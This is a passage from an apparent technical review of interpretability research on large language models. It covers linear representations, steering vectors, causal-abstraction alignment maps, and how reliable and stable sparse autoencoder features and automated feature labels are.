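In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the best-known steering experiment. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, to find a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it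 answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the direction. However, this strength is far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows more clearly what the direction can do than what it usually does.

Networks may also use directions because the next layer can read them easily. Each unit in that layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which is how a direction is read, so it can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, in idealised networks, applying either of two common non-linear functions after this sum generally weakens the linear structure the layer has just computed and cannot improve it. This suggests that linear structure comes from the learned weights.

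### Room for many directions

If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,000 units could hold at most 4,000 concepts, and a language model seems to need many more. Superposition would solve this by letting directions overlap, but then each concept can interfere with the readings of others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many concepts can fit despite this interference.

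They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that an activation *x* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

*Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is also a probe vector *b* whose dot product with the activation, *b·x*, is close to the feature's strength. The best probe vector may differ from the direction that adds the feature to the activation. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text with strength 2 for "cat" and 1 for "happy" then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the "cat" direction is 2.6, which is too high because the two directions overlap. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy" and gives the correct strength, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. A good probe vector may therefore be a poor steering vector.

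When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probe vectors can remove all the interference between features, but the interference can stay small if few features are active at once. If at most *k* features are active, and each adds less than ε/*k* to another's reading, the total error stays below ε. Garg and colleagues use this to show that on the order of k² log m units are enough to store *m* features. They also prove that no linear scheme can store them in far fewer units.

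Since *m* appears only inside the logarithm, squaring the number of stored features only about doubles the number of units required. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has units. The number of features active at the same time matters more, because doubling it roughly quadruples the number of units required, whereas under non-linear reading it would only about double it. The result answers the objection that a layer has too little room to represent concepts as directions, but it doesn't show that trained networks store them this way.

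### Circles, spirals and onions

The strong form also doesn't fit some of the concepts that researchers have examined, because a single direction isn't enough to represent them. Lee and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees past the one before. A day's value along Monday's axis is the cosine of its angle. Tuesday and Sunday are both 51.4 degrees from Monday, on opposite sides, so both have a value of about 0.62 and this axis cannot separate them. Tilting the axis 10 degrees towards Tuesday separates them, at 0.75 and 0.48, but puts Wednesday between Sunday and Saturday. No single axis can preserve the order of a week that returns to its start.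 Adding a second axis at right angles to Monday's places Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), and moving to the next day is then always the same 51.4-degree turn.

The circle is a counterexample to the idea that every concept has one direction. But it lies in a plane, so it is consistent with the looser idea that a concept can occupy a linear subspace of several dimensions. A linear probe can still pick out Monday, because no other day has a reading above 0.9 on Monday's axis.

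Several language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition problems as points on a spiral that circles an axis while moving along it. Another kind of code is harder to reconcile with the idea that concepts are directions. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the possible states formed layers like those of an onion.

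A simplified version shows why linear probes fail here. Let symbol A have the direction (1, 0) and symbol B the direction (0, 1), and let the second position shrink a symbol to a tenth of its size. The four sequences of two symbols become:

| Sequence | Activation | Is the second symbol A? |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | yes |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | no |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | yes |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | no |

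All four points lie on a straight line, and the answers along it alternate between yes and no, so no linear probe can separate the yes answers from the no answers with a single cut-off, although the activation records the whole sequence.

Researchers disagree about how far non-linear codes extend to large language models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write that they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. They describe the weekday circle as a linear feature with several dimensions, whereas Lee and colleagues count both the circle and the number spiral as non-linear. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. A researcher who wants to steer a model by adding one vector needs the stricter meaning, under which the circle is non-linear.

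### Where steering is unreliable

Steering tests this stricter version on behaviours that people care about. In contrastive activation addition, a common method, a researcher collects pairs of prompts in which one prompt shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. The researcher subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's, averages the differences over all pairs, and adds the resulting steering vector to the model's activations as it generates text.

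Steering vectors work on average for many behaviours, but unevenly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence that the same vector can have a strong effect on one prompt, no effect on another, and the opposite of the intended effect on a third. Steering barely changes some behaviours. Strong steering can also make the model's text worse, and a vector built from one kind of prompt may fail on another kind.

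Braun investigated why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others by testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual prompts pointed in similar directions. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) resembles both, but the average of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) is (0.1, 0.3), which resembles neither. Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can compute both quantities in advance, which may help them predict which behaviours will respond to steering.

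Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they do not rule out the possibility that the human label is too broad. A label such as a personality trait may cover several things that the model represents separately, each with a good direction of its own, and averaging across them would then produce a poor direction.

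Braun also used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found *the* direction for a concept. All these results come from one fairly small model from 2023, and larger models may respond differently.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

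There is a clear precedent for a label being wrong while the representation is fine. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small language model, only on sequences of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white stones. The model's activations turned out to contain the state of the board. Researchers initially concluded that this representation was non-linear.

Linear probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues report that these probes reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer.

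Knowing whose turn it is makes it easy to convert between calling a stone "black" or "white" and calling it "mine" or "yours", but the conversion isn't linear. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 stands for Black to move and −1 for White to move, then the stone is black when the product of the two numbers is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of these two with a cut-off gives the right colour in all four cases. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine or yours" lets it apply the same rule at every move.

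People use both pairs of concepts when they play Othello, so H included the pair that the network represents linearly, but the researchers who tried colours had picked the other pair. A linear probe may therefore perform poorly because the network doesn't represent the property, represents it non-linearly, or represents a closely related property linearly. The strong form is also harder to refute than it looks, because its defenders can answer a counterexample by suggesting that a better choice of concept would be linear, as it was here.

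### More flexible maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky to use more flexible methods to handle non-linear codes. The paper examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A network passes if interventions on it have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

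One of their tasks uses sentences about two people. In a story about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". A possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test it, a researcher runs the model on two sentences, one with each order of names, and copies the part of the activation that supposedly records the giver's position from the second run into the first. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer in the first run should switch to the other name. The share of these swaps that produce the predicted result is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

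The researcher must also decide which part of the activation to copy. In practice, a program learns an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back. A non-linear map can bend the space, while a linear map is limited to operations such as rotation.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any algorithm that solves a task match any network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that each activation still identifies the input it came from, and that for any given output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then do the algorithm's computation itself, like a lookup table. It identifies both inputs, looks up what the algorithm would answer after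 the swap, and chooses an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments on Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, show that a program can learn such maps in practice. Only the two largest models learned the task with the names. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. For the largest model, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only started to master the task around step 3,000. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

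In a second task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the relevant variables. But with non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all layers, except for the algorithm that copies the first item, where it never rose much above 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

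Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss non-linear structure, but one who allows any map can find structure that isn't there. Researchers can't tell from the network's activations alone which maps to allow. Those who study probes faced a similar question about how flexible a probe should be, and never agreed on an answer.

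### Generalisation as a test

One reply is to test the maps on new cases. Sutter and colleagues did this in the task with two people, and the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. They accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, and suggest that generalisation should be central to such tests.

Geiger and colleagues develop this reply. They accept the theorem and compare it with older philosophical arguments that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map. But they deny that every such claim *explains* the network, because a contrived map doesn't help people predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite experiments in which causal variables found with linear maps did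 help predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as being asked whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers when earlier questions had used dollars.

On this view, linear maps are a reasonable default because they are close to operations the network itself performs, but they are not correct by definition, and other systems may need other maps. This seems the best available way out of the dilemma because it replaces an argument about which maps are allowed with a test that a map can fail.

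However, linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with one added unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject and affects nothing. The first coordinate is this unit, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both words are singular, so their activations might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). An intervention then takes the axis halfway between the two coordinate axes and replaces the value for "man" along it with the value for "woman". This changes the activation for "man" to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, which it never does in English or in this model.

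Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found the false link between gender and verbs in a real model, Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also proved that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

A second example was more plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers used a linear map to find what seemed to be this carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing its value with the value from a sum without a carry was meant to change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests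 that the model didn't need the supposed carry to add, even though changing it could change the answer. An ablation that changes little isn't conclusive, but the geometry supports the same interpretation. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, number agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could align.

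### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" cannot be answered as it stands. The results above differ by model, layer, feature and the data used for the test, so a claim that leaves out any of these is too vague to test. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state all four and say which of two claims they are making.

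The first claim is about representation. A feature is linearly represented if there are weights *W* and an offset *b* such that *W·x* + *b* predicts the feature from the activation *x* with an average error no larger than a preset limit. The second claim is about use, and it also requires that a specified intervention on the activation changes the network's output in the way the feature implies.

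The claim "OthelloGPT represents the board linearly" is not testable in this sense, because it is true under one description of the board and false under another. A testable version is that a linear probe at the model's fourth layer can tell the current player's stones from the opponent's with at most 2% error on these games. The reported 99% accuracy supports this version. Showing that the model uses this information to choose moves would also require an intervention.

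Stating claims in this way makes them much narrower. Many papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method, often based on results for a different layer or an unrelated feature. Their observations remain valid, but those results don't justify the method unless someone has also tested the layer and feature in question. Lee and colleagues compare this with physics, where the universe doesn't change while researchers gather evidence about it. Developers keep replacing language models, so a direction found in one model has to be tested again in the next.

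## Features found without human labels

A probe can find only concepts that researchers choose to look for, so they also use methods that split activations into features without labelled examples. Researchers then name the features. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Anthropic used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Why single units are not enough

The easiest way to look for features without labels is to study a layer's units one at a time. This worked for the sentiment neuron, but many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features' directions overlap and each unit contributes to many features.

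Suppose a layer with two units stores three features as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The first unit's value rises when either A or C is present. Someone who collected the texts with the highest values for this unit would find a mixture of two topics and might conclude that the unit has no clear meaning.

The overlap does little harm if A and C never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two features as the product of three numbers: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. A and C have an overlap of 0.6, but if A stands for tax law and C for cake recipes, they are rarely active together, so the interference is close to zero. This is why a method for undoing superposition can start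 by assuming that only a few features are active at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying, while the model itself stays unchanged. It handles each activation *x* in four steps:

1. *Encode.* The SAE multiplies *x* by a table of weights and adds offsets, which gives one score for each feature in its dictionary. The dictionary is much larger than the layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 units.
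2. *Keep few features active.* The SAE sets negative scores to zero. In the common TopK design, it also sets all but the *k* highest scores to zero.
3. *Decode.* It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction, x̂.
4. *Compare.* During training, a program adjusts the weights to bring x̂ closer to *x*.

In symbols, the first three steps are

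z = f(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where *z* lists the strengths of the features, *f* is the rule from step 2, and the columns of W₂ are the features' directions. In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the features' strengths multiplied by λ, a number that sets how strongly to discourage using many features. TopK designs can drop the second term because they limit the number of active features directly.

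Suppose an SAE uses the three directions above for both encoding and decoding, all offsets are zero and *k* is 1. For the activation (1, 2), the scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for C. The SAE keeps only C and reconstructs 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. A and B together would reconstruct (1, 2) exactly, but *k* = 1 allows only one feature. C alone reconstructs the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly. If the model produces many activations like (1.2, 1.6), training will tend to give the dictionary a direction like C.

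Human concepts enter this process only when someone looks at the texts that activate a feature and labels it. Early SAEs on small language models had features for DNA sequences and legal terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that automatically written explanations fitted SAE features better than they fitted several alternatives. This held even when the test used random text instead of the text that activated a feature most strongly, although all scores were lower.

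SAEs are trained only to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from few features, so they might learn features that the model never uses. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which might make it possible to check that the model will never lie. That check would require the SAE's features to be the ones the model itself uses.

### Features that split and features with gaps

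A feature in a small dictionary often breaks up into several features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. If a model had one fixed set of units, the larger dictionary should instead contain the features of the smaller one plus some new ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Others could replace features that the smaller SAE already had. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of them were combinations of simpler ones. In related work, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such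 as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its features are not necessarily more basic.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B had one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a small "l". Anyone who wants a single feature for the letter can combine the two.

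They also found a worse problem, which they call absorption. One feature in another Gemma-2-2B dictionary seemed to detect words that start with "s". It activated on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A different feature, which responds to forms of "short", activated instead.

The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time to find which one carried that information. Removing the "short" feature lowered the score of the correct letter far more than removing any other. Once they had taken out only the part of that feature that pointed along a probe's direction for "starts with s", removing the rest had little effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

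The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" has both at strength 1. Two separate features describe the word with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions describes it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with "s", the SAE can merge the two for this word and leave the general feature inactive without losing accuracy.

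In a simulation with four features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When they changed the data so that the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE unit representing the first stopped activating whenever the second was present. They found this effect, called absorption, in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in SAEs that allowed fewer active features.

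Absorption makes a label misleading in a way that is hard to notice. The examples that activate the "starts with s" feature all fit its label, so a person who looks only at those will not see the words that start with s but don't activate it. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise fail to activate on some instances of deception.

Linear probes detect first letters better than SAE features do. For each letter of the alphabet, Chanin and colleagues compared a probe with the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The "starts with s" feature scored 0.81. No SAE in the published Gemma-2-2B collection matched the probes. SAEs that allowed few active features tended to miss cases, while those that allowed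 many tended to give false alarms.

This is partly to be expected, because the probe was trained on labelled words and the SAE was not. Still, someone who wants to monitor a model for a known concept can usually collect labels. Barez and colleagues advise that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when the concept is already known. That leaves SAEs for finding concepts nobody has thought of, where there is no probe to compare them with.

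### The same data, different starting points

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

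The researchers then paired each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other so as to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were. Across nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other SAE.

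Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a list of the features the model uses.

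A larger study suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a similar direction in about 75% of the other 95. Roughly 52% of the features reappeared in almost every run, and 10% in almost none.

The stable features also contributed much more to the reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and passed the results back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features only slightly worsened the reconstructions and GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones worsened both much more. Unstable features more often tracked surface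 details of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. This can happen because different sets of axes can describe the same space. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe every point in a plane, and so does the same pair turned by 45 degrees. An SAE that has to cover the plane may settle on either pair, depending on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane, and an SAE's versions of these features reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, while the remaining 80 almost always reappeared. Real concepts that need several dimensions, such as the days of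 the week, might cause the same ambiguity. In that case, naming each axis would be a mistake, because the choice of axes would come from the SAE rather than the model.

The two studies used different models and different rules for a match, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds shrank as dictionaries grew, so 16,384 features on GPT-2 is a fairly easy case. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, more training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. The original SAE design was far more stable than TopK, with under 1% unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

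### Random networks and known answers

Kim and colleagues had shown the weakness of saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same method on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens.

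The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This fits their suggestion that text has a structure of rare, distinct items, which a random network passes on. If so, an SAE can find easily explained features in a network that has learned nothing.

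Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a handful of tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores did not capture this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds also distinguishes the two. When they trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, explanations could still score highly, but few features reappeared across seeds. Stability is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a convincing explanation is.

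Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. When all the true features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the rest only 7 to 9%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and a rare feature might be the one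 that matters most for safety.

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version, the feature directions were random and training could not change them. In a milder version, each direction could move, but its cosine with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

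| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Score of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 | not listed here |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The first row is for one SAE design and the other two are for another. The last row is for a test of whether swapping feature strengths can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

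Korznikov and colleagues take the near-ties in the middle column as a sign that the usual tests cannot show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. That is reasonable for the explanation scores. But a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, leaving considerable room for learning, and the SAEs whose directions could not move at all did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

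### Features that follow a concept but have no effect

Even a feature that matches a concept perfectly may play no part in the model's computation. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) studied this in small transformers trained on artificial languages with known rules. One language was arithmetic written with the operator first, so "+ 3" needs exactly one more expression to be complete. Another was a simple fragment of English. The models followed the rules more than 99% of the time.

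In the arithmetic model, one SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed. In the English model, another was active only on adjectives. Both look like clear matches for human concepts.

The researchers then held each feature at a fixed value while the model generated text. If the arithmetic feature controlled when the model stopped, holding it at its maximum should have made the model write one more expression and finish. Instead, the model wrote four more expressions when a sequence needed four, whether the feature was at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. Sequences that needed one, two or eight were also unaffected. Changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the output's grammar or share of adjectives.

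One possible reason is that the arithmetic model keeps a running count in some other form. The "exactly one left" feature could be derived from that count without the count depending on it. The label would then correctly describe when the feature is active but be wrong about what it does.

The evidence from large language models is more favourable, at least for some features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to work out which tokens each feature should make more likely. They selected features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified.

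These predictions were tested by setting a selected feature to zero on a text that strongly activated it and measuring the change in the score of the feature's top token. For comparison, the same was done with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 points on the model's internal score, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

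These features affect the output as their tokens suggest. But Liu and Deng chose them because the weights predicted such an effect, and the effect is on particular words. Menon and colleagues' features stood for grammatical roles and unfinished structure, which are less closely tied to any single word. Abstract labels like these still require an intervention on each feature.

### The case for atomic features

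In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest recent argument that SAEs find real units. They assume the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of a few directions from one long list. They call the features on this list atoms and ask what SAEs should find if the atoms exist.

The first result is a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that a dictionary of *M* atoms describes every activation exactly as a sum of at most *K* atoms, that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for these sums to be separated back into their atoms, and that the inputs combine the atoms in sufficiently varied ways. Then no other dictionary of *M* features can describe every activation exactly using at most *K* features at a time, and no dictionary of that size can do it with fewer than *K*. A dictionary with fewer than *M*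 features would need at least 2*K* active features for some inputs.

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom, and they are trained on only some kinds of text. Under Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, a dictionary that is too small should still approximately recover the atoms most common in its training data, and a larger one should recover more of them. For this to hold, the dictionary must reconstruct nearly as well as possible for its size and use about the right number of active features, and no two atoms can always occur together.

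They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has a very small vocabulary. This person could invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe both in one word, but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own as a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The words "tree" and "sidewalk" take up the same two places in the vocabulary and describe more situations in fewer words. Even a small vocabulary therefore tends to contain the ordinary words.

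The theory also explains splitting and absorption. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a dog or a cat is also about a pet. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately. On this account, a broad feature that splits should come back once the dictionary is large enough.

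Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts and again counted directions as matching if their cosine was at least 0.7.

- *Size.* In dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
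- *Training data.* Dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it, shared between 26 and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median of 1% and at most 15%. Similarity between the collections is therefore unlikely to explain all the overlap.
- *Broad and narrow features.* For word beginnings, places and biological species, dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 features were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories. One feature for texts beginning with "a" detected 96% of those beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary. In a dictionary with 2,048 features the figure was 24%, and in the largest it was 95%.

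The last result is directly relevant to absorption. Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in larger dictionaries and doubted that changing the size or sparsity would solve it. Peng and colleagues suggest that those dictionaries were still too small or allowed too few active features. In their own experiments, the dip at medium sizes vanished when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest. But they studied one embedding per text, whereas Chanin and colleagues studied the activations for single tokens inside a language model. These results don't show whether the broad features would also return in such activations, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test.

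The theory also predicts only that many features should match, without giving a percentage, so both 26% and 59% count in its favour. Features that don't match may be rare atoms, mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate, or artifacts of the method. The proof guarantees recovery of only a share of the atoms, and that share shrinks as the dictionary grows, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations. Even so, the persistence of features across dictionary sizes is hard to reconcile with the view that SAEs divide activation space arbitrarily.

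Even if atoms exist, they may not be human concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and AI systems may both be under pressure to describe the world with few concepts at a time, and so arrive at similar ones. They note that nearly all human languages have words for things such as "river", "knee" and "red". But their theorem compares dictionaries for the same set of activations, and does not show that two systems must share their atoms. In the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 features (roughly 8%) had a counterpart in the other model that was active in closely matching cases. The matches included trade tariffs, comments in computer code and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant. Both models had learned from text written by people, which would favour human concepts in any case. A feature that appears in every dictionary is a good candidate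 for a machine concept, but someone still has to find out what it represents, and the best available word may fit only some of the cases in which it is active.

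## Putting features and activations into words

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields a numbered list of features, and someone still has to describe each one in words. This step can introduce new errors, because a feature that corresponds to a real machine concept may still be given a misleading label.

### How automated labelling works

SAEs have too many features for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use language models to write the labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure:

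1. Run a large collection of text through the model and save passages that activate the feature, typically those that activate it most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a second language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model only this description, and have it predict how active the feature will be on other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity. The closer the match, the higher the label's score.

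If the strongest passages contain words such as "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". The language model in step 3 should then predict high activity on a passage about geometry and none on a recipe.

The score measures only how well the label matches the feature's activity, so even a feature with almost no effect on the output, such as Menon and colleagues' adjective feature, can have a label with a perfect score.

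### Labels that fit only some of the cases

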